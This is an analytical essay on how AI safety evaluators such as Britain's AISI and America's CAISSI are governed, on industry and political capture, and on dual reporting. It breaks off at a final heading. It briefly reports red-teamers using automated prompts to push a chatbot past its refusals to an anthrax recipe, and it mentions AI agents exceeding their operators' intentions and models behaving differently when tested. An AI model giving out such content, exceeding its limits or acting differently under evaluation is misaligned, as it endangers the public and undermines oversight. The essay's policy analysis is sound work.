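# How AI safety bodies can answer to both a ministry and an independent authority

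## What AI safety bodies do and whom they answer to

An AI safety body is a public organisation that tests advanced AI models for weak safeguards and for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counts seven jurisdictions with such a body or something close to it. It describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical bodies inside government that dealt only with the safety of advanced AI. None of the three had the power to regulate.

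"Evaluator" is a convenient general word for a body of this kind, because its main work is testing. The two best-documented evaluators are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both belong to governments that also want their AI industries to grow. An evaluator in that position will eventually find something that its own minister, or the company that gave it access, would rather keep quiet. It then matters a great deal whom the evaluator has to tell, and who can stop it from telling them.

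### Testing a model

Before release, only the developer has the model, so an evaluator needs the developer's permission to test it. One purpose of testing is to find out how the model could help a person with bad intentions if it had no safeguards. Developers often give CAISSI, a centre within the standards institute NIST, versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (the centre was then called CAISI). By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

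The evaluator also wants to know how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse). In May 2026 The New York Times described four AISI specialists asking a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a recipe. AISI's "red team" (people who attack a system to find its faults) also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

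AISI often measures a model's capabilities by how long a skilled person would need to do the same task. One test is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human hacker about 20 hours. Narayan (2026), Britain's minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that, by AISI's figures, the length of the cyber tasks that models reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. AISI also studies whether models recognise a test and behave differently in it, which could make every other result unreliable.

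The American centre also evaluates models after release. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, as NIST reported, and later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the evaluator needs nobody's permission. Its findings come too late to change the release, but they can still inform buyers. The centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support evaluation at the point of purchase.

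The safety bodies tell developers about the weaknesses they find and send warnings to security agencies. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told The New York Times that developers try to fix the weaknesses and report back. In the United States, experts from across government take part in the testing and comment on it through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that the centre convenes. AISI also publishes some of its results. It released its findings on Mythos, a model that Anthropic had held back for fear of its hacking ability, six days after the company announced the model. But AISI keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies.

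AISI cannot make anybody act. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. AISI cannot block a release, and companies do not tell its researchers how they train their best models. CAISSI also works through voluntary agreements, and the framework for testing advanced models that the White House finalised in August 2026 is voluntary too. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that officials had not disclosed the document or the date when companies would begin to use it.

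An evaluator without powers depends largely on its reputation. Some developers told the European think tank CFG that they worked with AISI because it did the best work, though CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained* labels this explanation as anecdotal. It fits the Mythos case, where AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. Still, a company that can choose its evaluator can also stop working with it.

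### Where the evaluators sit

AISI began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, and became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" with "Security". In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the new name better described the staff's existing work, which covered risks such as chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud but left bias and free speech to others in his department. But he also added a team on criminal misuse, to work with the Home Office. According to a letter from the same time, UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute*, the institute's purpose is to build scientific evidence for policymakers.

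The larger change came in July 2026, when Andy Burnham abolished AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, on his first day as prime minister. The UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) explains that the department's functions would go where they could serve as "vital engines of growth". According to the UK government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* page, they went to a new business department, the culture department and the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. Press accounts focused on the business department. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* placed functions from research funding to digital programmes under the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, and Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition* described the old department's duties as folded into his. Burnham also had Narayan,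 the AI minister who reports AISI's findings to Parliament, attend cabinet.

CAISI is one level further down, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, it originated in an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. It was first called the US AI Safety Institute. President Trump repealed the order, but the institute survived. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saying that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its main role as more or less the same.

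That is fair as far as the testing goes, but Lutnick's department also told the centre to defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and to work for American dominance of international standards. In March 2026 NIST (2026) put the adoption of AI across the American economy at the top of the centre's focus areas, so the same few people were expected to find faults in American models and to help promote them.

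The center's current name comes from a September 2026 order in which Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Tom's Hardware describes the order in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are nearly word for word those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

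The centre kept its formal home in government, but the White House was taking a larger part in running it. In the spring of 2026 Lutnick invited two White House officials, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by the news site The Information. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

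Staff at the European Union's AI Office both evaluate general-purpose models for "systemic risk" and enforce the AI Act, the Union's law on AI. The office is part of DG Connect, the European Commission's department for communications networks and technology. In 2024, CFG thought that combining these roles might make it harder to win companies' trust, and doubted that the office could do a safety institute's work at all. Part of its evidence was that the office's safety unit still had no head more than 104 days after launch, though this may reflect slow hiring more than a flaw in the structure.

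Japan's institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency. Canada set aside C$50 million for an institute in its 2024 budget, before publishing much about how it would work. South Korea joined the 2024 agreement that created a network of institutes, but had also announced few details of its own plans when CFG wrote.

### Ministry, developers, legislature

An evaluator's ministry, the department that houses, funds or directs it, has the most influence over it. Kyle and Lutnick each announced a new name for their evaluator and gave a new description of its mandate. The ministry's influence also extends to the evaluator's dealings with companies. According to NIST's May 2026 release, the centre had renegotiated earlier agreements with developers to reflect directives from the commerce secretary.

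Developers have a different kind of influence because they decide what evaluators can see. CAISI describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in the American government, so it serves the same firms whose models it tests. Araujo and colleagues reported a concern that closeness to industry, though productive, might make the institutes less impartial. Their study dates from 2024, when the institutes were about a year old, and did not test whether the concern was justified.

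The tie to the legislature and the public is by far the weakest. When AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) went beyond what their operators intended in the summer of 2026, Parliament heard about it from the minister, in Narayan's written statement, which covered incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported. However, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) records that AISI appeared before a Commons committee on 13 October, on a panel with senior government officials.

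The House of Commons appointed that committee to examine all of the business department's spending, administration and policy, so its members have to divide their time between AI safety and business, science and trade. In August, members of Congress began asking why the American centre had stopped publishing its test reports, though NIST has since issued guidance, under the centre's new name, on handling incidents.

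### The terms

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of *accountability*, which has three conditions: others can see what you do, a competent body can make you justify it, and that body can impose consequences. The treasurer of a tennis club is accountable in this sense if she has to show the members the books and answer their questions, and they can vote her out. AISI's relation to its minister plausibly meets all three conditions, while its relation to the Commons committee partly meets the first two. Committee members can question AISI and criticise it in print, but they can only recommend what should happen next.

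A body is *independent* of someone who can neither give it instructions nor punish it for its decisions, so the term makes sense only when we name that someone. A driving examiner is independent of a driving school if the school can neither tell him whom to pass nor have him sacked for failing its pupils, even if he takes orders from the agency that employs him. Journalists sometimes call CAISI an independent division of the Commerce Department. It may well be independent of AI companies, but it is hard to see how it could be independent of the commerce secretary, who issues its directives.

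*Capture* happens when a public body comes to serve somebody other than the public. It doesn't require bribery. For example, a house surveyor who gets most of his work from one estate agent might gradually stop mentioning damp. Industry capture occurs when an evaluator goes easy on the firms it examines, and political capture occurs when ministers or officials shape or withhold its findings to suit themselves. A body can suffer from both.

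*Dual reporting* is a formal duty to report to two authorities, neither of which can stop the report to the other. For example, a school nurse might have to report a measles outbreak to both the head teacher and the public health office. The head teacher could not stop the report to the health office, even if she feared the publicity. An evaluator would report to the ministry and to an independent authority, meaning one that the ministry cannot instruct, such as a legislature or an audit office.

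*Joint duty* is a posting in which an official serves a second or shared institution while keeping a career in their original one. Similarly, a hospital nurse might spend two years at a clinic that the hospital runs with a university, while remaining in line for promotion at the hospital.

*Separation of powers* means dividing powers among different people when it would be dangerous for one person to hold them all. In many offices, for example, the person who approves an invoice cannot also pay it. The Commons committee proposes a similar division for AI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the rules. The AI Office in Brussels, by contrast, handles both evidence and enforcement.

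### Answerable to nobody, or only to the ministry

An evaluator should have to answer to someone, because its staff handle models with the safeguards removed and know how to break the safeguards on the rest. They also advise on which dangers deserve a government's attention, though nobody elected them. Rost's test of legitimacy is whether the people affected by a decision can assess the reasons for it. A body that owed no one an explanation would fail that test however good its science was. The Commons committee also insists that a government answerable to Parliament must decide what risk is acceptable.

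If a safety body answers only to a ministry, its warnings may not reach Parliament or the public. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that, around the beginning of December 2026, Burnham asked AISI to publish a letter in which it had briefed him on the growing risks of AI. The system worked well here, since the specialists warned the prime minister and he wanted the country to read the warning. But the letter was published because he asked for it. Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI, so no statute would have required AISI to send the same warning to Parliament if he had chosen to withhold it.

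The American case is more worrying. Two former government officials say in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that CAISSI's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the centre's findings could be altered or muted to please the technology industry. The article identifies no altered findings, so it is evidence that the centre is exposed to pressure, not that it has given way. Others, unnamed in the article, argue that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, since a warning is of little use if nobody with power reads it, and AISI's letter is an example of what closeness can do.

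CAISI does not have dual reporting in the sense above, though on paper it might seem to answer to both the Commerce Department and the White House. The president is in charge of both and can suppress a report made to either. A second report protects an evaluator's findings only if it goes to somebody whom neither the first recipient nor that recipient's boss can overrule.

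## How an evaluator is captured by industry or by government

Scholars developed the theory of capture by studying agencies that set prices or decide who may enter a trade. An evaluator does neither, but it can still do a developer or a minister a large favour by keeping quiet about a fault or by testing too lightly to find it.

### How firms win over the people who check them

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit. According to *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), his theory predicts that a group with a lot to gain and an easy way to take political action will beat a group with less to gain and more difficulty acting. Suppose a safety test would delay a model and cost its developer $50 million, but would spare 50 million people an average of $2 each in fraud losses. The public would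 gain $100 million, twice the developer's loss. But the developer will hire lobbyists to avoid that loss, while hardly anyone will contact their MP over $2.

Stigler was thinking of firms that use regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss think the more worrying cases of recent decades are what they call corrosive capture, where firms get rules weakened or feebly enforced. Both could happen in AI. Large developers might welcome expensive tests that start-ups couldn't afford, or they might prefer easy tests that everybody passes.

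Easy tests would also reassure the public. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision, while the supervision was almost entirely nominal. Araujo and colleagues reported a similar worry that voluntary cooperation between the AI institutes and companies might reduce the appetite for effective regulation.

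Firms also know things that the people checking them don't. The Nobel Prize (2018) committee's background paper on the economist Jean Tirole describes a model he built with Jean-Jacques Laffont, in which a regulator sees what a firm spent but not how cheaply it could have done the work. For example, if a government wants a bridge and only the builder knows whether it will cost $60 million or $100 million, the government has to offer $100 million to be sure of getting it. A builder with low costs then keeps the extra $40 million, which economists call an information rent.

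When a developer tells AISI that a stronger safeguard would take six months to build, AISI may have to take the developer's word for it. Its researchers can see how the model behaves, but companies don't tell them how they train their best models. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole connect an interest group's power to this kind of gap between what the industry knows and what its political overseers know.

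Officials can also adopt a firm's way of thinking without getting anything in return. James Kwak, a legal scholar who contributed to Carpenter and Moss's book, calls this *cultural capture*. Regulators who deal with an industry every day pick up its assumptions and vocabulary, perhaps without noticing, and eventually find it hard to imagine another approach. For example, AISI's red team needed six hours to get hacking tips from ChatGPT. That might look respectable to someone who compares it only with other chatbots, but alarming to someone who used to inspect chemical plants. An evaluator that recruits mainly from the field it examines will have plenty of people of the first kind.

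An evaluator can also be captured by the hope of future favours. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) finds such favours in workshops, public firms and universities, as well as in defence contracting, where firms give jobs to civil servants they have dealt with. Defence contractors also do subtler favours, such as taking the blame when officials fail, or not objecting too strongly to decisions they think are wrong. Bribes are rare because they leave evidence. A job offer is safer because the contractor can say it hired the official for her talent, and that may be true. The two sides don't need to promise anything if they expect to deal with each other for years, because each can count on the other to return a favour.

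Firms can make threats as well. Carpenter and Moss cite models by Ernesto Dal Bó and Rafael Di Tella, among others, in which a regulator wants to serve the public but fears political or legal retaliation. A developer that voluntarily lends its models to an evaluator has an easier threat, since it can just stop lending them. It wouldn't have to state the threat, because the evaluator's staff already know it could do this.

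### The price of an honest report

Tirole's paper, published as a journal article in 1986, describes three roles. An *agent* works on behalf of a *principal*, and a *supervisor* watches the agent and reports to the principal. In one of Tirole's examples, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and a production engineer inspects a sample. The owner sees only that the parts have arrived, so she depends on the engineer to find out how many are faulty.

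If the owner can see everything that passes between the engineer and the worker, she can pay the engineer the same wage whatever he reports, and he has no reason to lie. But if the worker can do him favours that she can't see, the two men do best when the engineer reports few faults and they share what the worker gains. In Tirole's extreme case, no payment will get the owner the truth, so she might as well not hire an engineer. Tirole doesn't think this holds everywhere. If the owner later observes something that depends on quality, such as customers returning the parts, she can tie the engineer's pay to that.

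An evaluator stands where the engineer stands, with a developer in place of the worker and the public, or a ministry acting for it, in place of the owner. We can put the argument as a simple inequality. Suppose an official finds evidence that would cost the developer an amount *D* if it came out. The developer would give up to *D* to keep it quiet, but most of that would never reach her, because hidden favours are wasteful. A job created just for her, for instance, might cost the company far more than it is worth to her. Let *k* be the fraction that does reach her. The developer can then offer her at most *kD*, so if *R* is her reward for reporting honestly, she has no financial reason to stay silent as long as

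*R* ≥ *kD*.

Suppose the evidence would delay a release and cost the developer $50 million, and *k* is 0.02, so 98% of the value is lost before it reaches her. Then *kD* is $1 million, far above a public salary. The salary doesn't count towards *R* anyway, because she gets it whether or not she reports.

These figures are illustrative, and *k* would be very hard to measure. If *k* were a tenth as large, *kD* would be $100,000, which is still a lot compared with a flat salary. With that smaller *k*, a delay that cost $500 million would bring *kD* back to $1 million.

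Plenty of officials would refuse $1 million out of conscience, which the inequality leaves out. It also leaves out the chance of getting caught. If the concealment has a probability *p* of being discovered, and discovery would cost the official *L*, the condition becomes *R* + *pL* ≥ *kD*. Suppose disgrace would cost her $3 million in future earnings and she gets no reward for honesty. A one-in-three chance of discovery then just matches the developer's $1 million, while with a one-in-ten chance the expected loss is only $300,000. Increasing the chance of discovery therefore has the same effect as paying a reward, and is probably a lot cheaper.

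Paying evaluators for bad news, for example $1 million for every serious fault, would give them a reason to exaggerate. How much this matters depends on whether somebody else can check the finding. If an attack makes a model produce a recipe for anthrax, another team with access can repeat the attack, so the finding is hard to fake, although an evaluator could still easily hide it. An evaluator can easily slant an overall judgement of whether a model is "too risky" in either direction.

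The other options are to reduce *k* or *D*. Banning gifts and jobs with developers reduces *k*, as does moving staff before they form long relationships. Tirole thinks this is one reason why organisations hire outside consultants, and why France has corps of senior civil servants who move between institutions. Laffont and Tirole conclude that organisations respond to the threat of capture by reducing *D*, which is what interest groups have at stake. AISI's lack of power to block a release has this effect, since a developer has less reason to suppress a finding that can't stop its product. This helps protect the finding, but has the drawback of making it less useful.

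A developer may also influence an evaluator before there is any finding to suppress. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to a supervisor who accepts a payment to stop looking. They find that the principal can ignore this danger if supervision is cheap and likely to turn something up. Searching a model for rare but dangerous behaviour may be expensive and unlikely to turn anything up. An evaluator that agreed to a shorter test or a weaker attack would have no finding to hide, and its published report could be entirely accurate.

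### When the ministry wants silence

A factory owner wants to know about faulty parts, but a ministry that promotes the AI industry may not want to know about faults in AI systems, or may not want anyone else to. Evidence of those faults might embarrass the minister, or hurt a company that the government has just persuaded to open an office in London.

This breaks the remedy, because the ministry controls *R*. It sets the evaluator's budget and decides who gets promoted, so an official who reports an unwelcome finding might lose $200,000 in future pay. Then *R* is minus $200,000, and the condition fails even if *k* is zero. Even if the evaluator banned its staff from accepting anything from a developer, the official would still hide the finding. A bigger reward wouldn't help either, because if the minister decides who gets a $1 million bonus, officials will earn it by pleasing the minister.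 The threat of discovery also gets weaker, because a ministry is unlikely to punish someone for hiding what it wanted hidden.

Tirole saw that collusion can happen at the top of a hierarchy as well as at the bottom. His examples are the police and the courts, which deal with each other for years but with each convict only briefly, and the officers of a conscript army. In both cases he thinks rules are needed to protect the people at the bottom. When an AI evaluator colludes, the public loses, even though it is supposed to be at the top of the hierarchy.

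Another hierarchy on Tirole's list fits better. In it, voters are the principal, the government is the supervisor and a regulated firm is the agent. The ministry is therefore a supervisor that a firm can win over. Citing earlier research, Tirole remarks that the American Department of Defense usually sides with its contractors when it reports to Congress. If the evaluator sits inside the ministry, a finding has to pass through two groups of people who might prefer to suppress it. Developers that win over the minister don't need to win over the evaluator. Voters will rarely notice, because they know so little about what the firm could have done differently.

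However, ministers are entitled to give instructions. When Peter Kyle said that AISI would leave bias and free speech to others in his department, he was setting priorities in public, and voters could judge him for it. It would have been different if he had shaped or withheld AISI's results.

The distinction between setting an evaluator's priorities and burying its findings is clear enough in principle, but a minister who chooses what to test can also avoid learning what he would rather not know. If he moved AISI's best people from testing a favoured company's models to a worthy project on fraud, it would be hard to say which he had done without knowing what he expected the testers to find. This is one reason political capture is so hard to prove.

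### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss define regulatory capture as a process that consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

1. Give an account of the public interest that others could show to be mistaken.
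2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended the change, and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

They set standards this strict because they think people diagnose capture far too easily. Every policy benefits somebody, so an investigator who looks for winners will always find some. Even the Olney letter is weaker evidence than it seems, because it records what one lawyer expected of the commission, not what the commission did. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into air transport until Congress abolished it, comes closest of the American cases to meeting all three standards, but even there the proof that airlines caused the shift "remains elusive".

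To apply the standards to an evaluator, we need an account of the public interest. A reasonable one is that, whoever made the model, an evaluator should look hardest where the harm would be greatest and tell somebody who can act on what it finds. You could dispute this account, perhaps by arguing that some findings are too dangerous to pass on, but Carpenter and Moss ask for an account that is open to dispute.

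Many of the facts that worry people about AISI and CAISI concern how closely they work with AI companies. Developers decide what AISI can see, its red team discusses weaknesses with them privately, and CAISI calls itself the industry's main point of contact in the American government. These ties give companies the means to influence an evaluator, but they aren't evidence that either body has treated any company leniently.

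There is also some evidence against capture at AISI. It let reporters watch its staff extract a recipe for anthrax from a chatbot, which a body protecting developers would be unlikely to do. AISI also published quickly on Anthropic's Mythos, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic had already said that it feared the model's hacking ability, so a report confirming this would not have embarrassed the company. AISI keeps a lot of its research private, so outsiders can't compare what it found with what it published.

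It is harder to judge whether CAISI's mandate is a sign of capture. The mandate now includes resisting foreign regulation and promoting the adoption of AI, which brings it closer to what the industry wants. Whether this also takes it further from the public interest depends on whether you think faster adoption is good for the public, as the administration evidently does. The mandate doesn't show that companies brought about the change. Carpenter and Moss also think that deregulation is less likely to count as capture when it comes through elections than when an agency starts it on its own. In 2026 the centre stopped publishing test reports. This looks more suspicious, because it made the centre's work harder to check, but it doesn't by itself show who wanted the reports stopped.

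For political capture, we have to adapt the third standard to ask whether officials deliberately changed or withheld findings to suit the government. By that standard, CAISSI's informal reporting to the White House shows only that it is exposed to pressure, though the plan to move three of its senior staff there would increase that exposure.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about the industry's influence on AI policy in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 the capture of academics and nine companies' management of information. The experts mainly feared weak regulation, no regulation at all, or regulation that favoured some goals too much. The interviews help identify where influence might enter, but they record what experts believed about policy in general, before AISI and CAISSI took their present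 form. They can't show whether any evaluator changed a result.

An article in ProMarket suggests that agencies might think harder about industry influence if outsiders scored their decisions on a widely accepted "index" of capture. It also says that such metrics don't exist yet and that few qualified people could apply them without bias.

The demand for proof of intent has a deeper problem. On Tirole's account, firms and officials will choose favours that leave no usable evidence, so the third standard will be hardest to meet where capture is most effective. The standard also fits cultural capture badly, since the officials involved may sincerely believe they are serving the public. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test may miss some real cases, but think this is better than the current habit of seeing capture everywhere.

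It seems right that anyone who accuses a particular official of selling out should be able to show it. But someone designing an evaluator doesn't have to accuse anybody. A bank locks its vault at night because there is a lot of money inside, whether or not it suspects a clerk. A large *kD*, or a ministry that can punish an unwelcome report, is a good reason to change the evaluator's design even if everyone who works there is honest.

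### Why evaluators stay close to developers anyway

Closeness to developers also helps evaluators learn about models. Araujo and colleagues credit the British and American institutes' good relations with leading companies for their private access to models before release. An evaluator that kept its distance might be impartial, but it could test only what any customer can buy, and only after the model was in use.

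In his paper, Tirole distinguishes between what a supervisor observes and what the supervisor reports to the principal. Economists before him had argued that long relationships help people observe each other better. Tirole added that they also make collusion easier, so less of what the supervisor observes reaches the principal. An evaluator who has tested one company's models for five years will know where to look for faults, but will also have friends at the company and so may report less.

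Suppose a model has ten serious faults. An evaluator on good terms with the developer finds eight and reports six, while a more distant one finds three and reports all three. The public is better off with the friendly evaluator, even though it withholds two faults. Carpenter and Moss would call this *weak capture*, where special interests reduce the benefits of regulation but the public still gains from it. They expect weak capture to be fairly common and warn against abolishing an agency because of it. Their book's conclusion describes capture as neither absolute nor one-dimensional. But if the friendly evaluator reported only two of the eight faults it found, the public would be better off with the distant one.

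The two missing reports might not matter much. Developers try to fix the weaknesses AISI tells them about privately, so a fault can disappear without the public hearing of it, and publishing some faults would mainly help attackers. But if only the developer knows about a fault, the developer decides whether it is worth fixing.

Araujo and colleagues suggest that the institutes could limit the risk of capture by being as transparent as possible and leaving regulation to other agencies. They admit there is also a case for the opposite arrangement, in which the people who understand the models also write the rules. Rotating staff would weaken their ties to developers, but it would also lose some of the knowledge that made those ties worthwhile.

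The reply is a good argument for access, but it doesn't show how much an evaluator leaves out. To an outsider, an evaluator that found eight faults and reported six looks the same as one that found six and reported them all. To tell them apart, somebody other than the developer and the ministry would have to read the evaluator's test records.

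## What changes when an evaluator answers to two authorities

Suppose a ministry suppresses embarrassing findings with probability 0.3. If the evaluator also sends each finding to an independent authority that suppresses them equally often, a finding stays hidden from the public only when both suppress it. If the two decisions are unrelated, this happens with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so adding the authority cuts the risk by 70%.

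But the decisions will often be related. The minister's party may have a majority on the committee that gets the second report, or the same developer may lobby both readers. Statisticians measure a link like this by its correlation, ρ, which is 0 when the decisions are unrelated and 1 when they always match. If each channel buries a finding with probability *p*, both do so with probability

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

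With *p* = 0.3, a correlation of 0.5 raises the risk from 0.09 to 0.195. At a correlation of 1, the risk is 0.3, the same as if the evaluator had sent only one report.

Adding more channels doesn't solve this. Suppose there are ten, and that half the time one person (a prime minister, say) effectively decides for all of them, while the rest of the time each decides alone. The correlation between any two channels is again 0.5. The probability that all ten bury the finding is about 0.15, which is higher than with two independent channels. Even a timid second authority, which buries findings with probability 0.6, does better than a bolder one with a correlation of 0.5 if the timid one is independent, because the probability that both authorities bury the finding is then only 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

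The independence of the two reporting lines matters more than their number. Before adding a third recipient, a designer should find out who could pressure the existing two. In the American case, the president could pressure both the Commerce Department and the White House, so the correlation between them is probably close to 1.

Nobody has measured ρ for an evaluator, so these figures only illustrate the reasoning. They also cover only what happens after the evaluator sends a finding. If the evaluator's own staff hide 20% of their findings, the total risk with two independent readers is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.09, or about 0.27. That is still much lower than the 0.44 with the ministry alone, but adding readers cannot bring the risk below 0.2 if they read only what the evaluator chooses to send.

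### Splitting the evidence

To do anything about that 20%, the second authority has to see some of the evidence for itself. In Tirole's model, a single supervisor sees the evidence and can take a bribe to hide it. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) instead considers several regulators, none of whom can be relied on to serve the public. The government divides both the tasks and the means of monitoring the firm among them. Laffont and Martimort find that this can protect against capture, because each regulator has less discretion to misuse and the regulators compete with each other.

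Suppose an official finds that a model's safeguards against hacking are weak. If its safeguards against biological weapons are sound, hiding her finding lets the release go ahead and saves the developer $50 million. If those safeguards are weak too, the release will be late anyway, and hiding her finding saves only $10 million. An official who ran both sets of tests knows which case she is in, and can ask for $50 million in favours when the biological tests come back clean. An official who ran only the hacking tests doesn't know, so she can ask for at most $10 million if she wants the developer to accept in either case.

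If only 2% of what a developer spends on favours reaches the official, as in the earlier example, the most she can gain falls from $1 million to $200,000. A much smaller reward for honesty, or a smaller chance of getting caught, is then enough to keep her honest.

The result depends on the official making only offers she is sure the developer will accept, which Laffont and Martimort call "safe". Their result holds for different kinds of firm and different orders of events only if offers are safe. An official willing to risk a refusal could still ask for $50 million. But a developer that refuses has learnt that she is corrupt, so the assumption seems reasonable for an official with a career to lose.

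Dual reporting does not by itself split access to the evidence, because an evaluator that sends both authorities the same report has still seen all the evidence and can leave some of it out. To get the benefit that Laffont and Martimort describe, the independent authority would need to see the evidence for itself, perhaps by reading the raw test logs or repeating a sample of the tests.

Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, compares a single regulator with two that act one after the other. With two regulators, the firm profits less from its private information, but resources are also allocated less efficiently. In AI testing, the loss might come from duplicated work, or from missing a danger that only someone who saw all the results would recognise.

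### Two sets of rewards

Answering to two authorities can cause trouble even when nobody is corrupt. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) studies an agent whose actions affect several principals, such as a brand manager who answers to both the marketing and the finance vice-president. The principals see the outcome but not what the agent did. Each independently announces what it will pay for every possible outcome, and the agent responds to the total. Bernheim and Whinston assume that the principals care only about their average gain, not about risk.

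The principals get the agent to act at the lowest total cost for whatever action it takes, but that action may be the wrong one. Under fairly general conditions, they achieve what they would have chosen together only if, by cooperating, they could have done as well without watching the agent as with watching it. This condition holds, for example, if the agent, like the principals, doesn't mind risk. Otherwise the agent will typically do too little, because each of *J* principals weighs only 1/*J* of the gain from extra effort against the whole cost of encouraging it.

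Suppose an extra month of testing is worth $50,000 each to the ministry and the independent authority, and the evaluator would need $60,000 in rewards to do it. The two would pay that together, since the testing is worth $100,000 to them combined, but neither would pay it alone.

Rewards can also cancel out. In Bernheim and Whinston's analysis, each principal can first undo what the others have offered and then add whatever she likes. *Incentives for Effort* (2009), a set of university lecture notes, works through a case with two tasks and two principals, each of whom cares about only one of the tasks. Suppose that a unit of success on a task is worth 1 to the principal who wants it. If the principals set rewards jointly, they pay a bonus per unit of

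1 / (1 + α*vk*),

where α is the agent's dislike of risk, *v* is the amount of luck in the result and *k* is how quickly effort becomes burdensome. If *n* principals act separately, the total bonus is

1 / (1 + *n*α*vk*).

If α*vk* is 1, principals acting jointly offer a bonus of 1/2. When two principals act separately, the one who wants the task done offers 2/3, but the other sets a penalty of 1/3 for the same success, so the agent receives only 1/3. With five principals, the total falls to 1/6. The penalty may simply save money, because an agent who works less hard on somebody else's task will accept a lower salary. A ministry that would rather not hear bad news has a stronger motive to discourage that work.

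*Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard, 2009) recounts how the economist Avinash Dixit used a model of this kind in 1996 to explain why public bodies typically offer weak financial incentives. Dixit's *Incentives and Organizations in the Public Sector* (2002) compares incentive theory with case studies of public bodies. Weak incentives have an advantage for an evaluator, since people on a flat salary have no financial reason to exaggerate. But they also mean that a small penalty from the ministry could outweigh anything the independent authority can offer.

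The lecture notes include a remedy. If each principal may reward only the outcome she cares about, the bonus goes back up to 1/2, even though the principals still act separately. For an evaluator, this means the ministry could reward or punish staff for how well they serve the ministry, but not for what they tell the independent authority. According to the notes, it is doubtful that anyone can keep such matters apart in politics. That doubt is fair, because a senior official who has read an embarrassing report is unlikely to forget it when deciding on promotions, so the rule would need to limit what that official can do to the people who wrote it.

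These models also leave out conscience and professional pride. The American Interest's *Principled Agents* (2013) points out that nobody pays doctors or software engineers by the piece, because the quality of their work is too hard to measure. We rely largely on their own standards. Many of an evaluator's staff would presumably report a dangerous fault even if doing so reduced their bonus. The models are better at predicting what happens to less dramatic work, such as an extra month of testing that neither authority wants to pay for.

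### When each authority leaves it to the other

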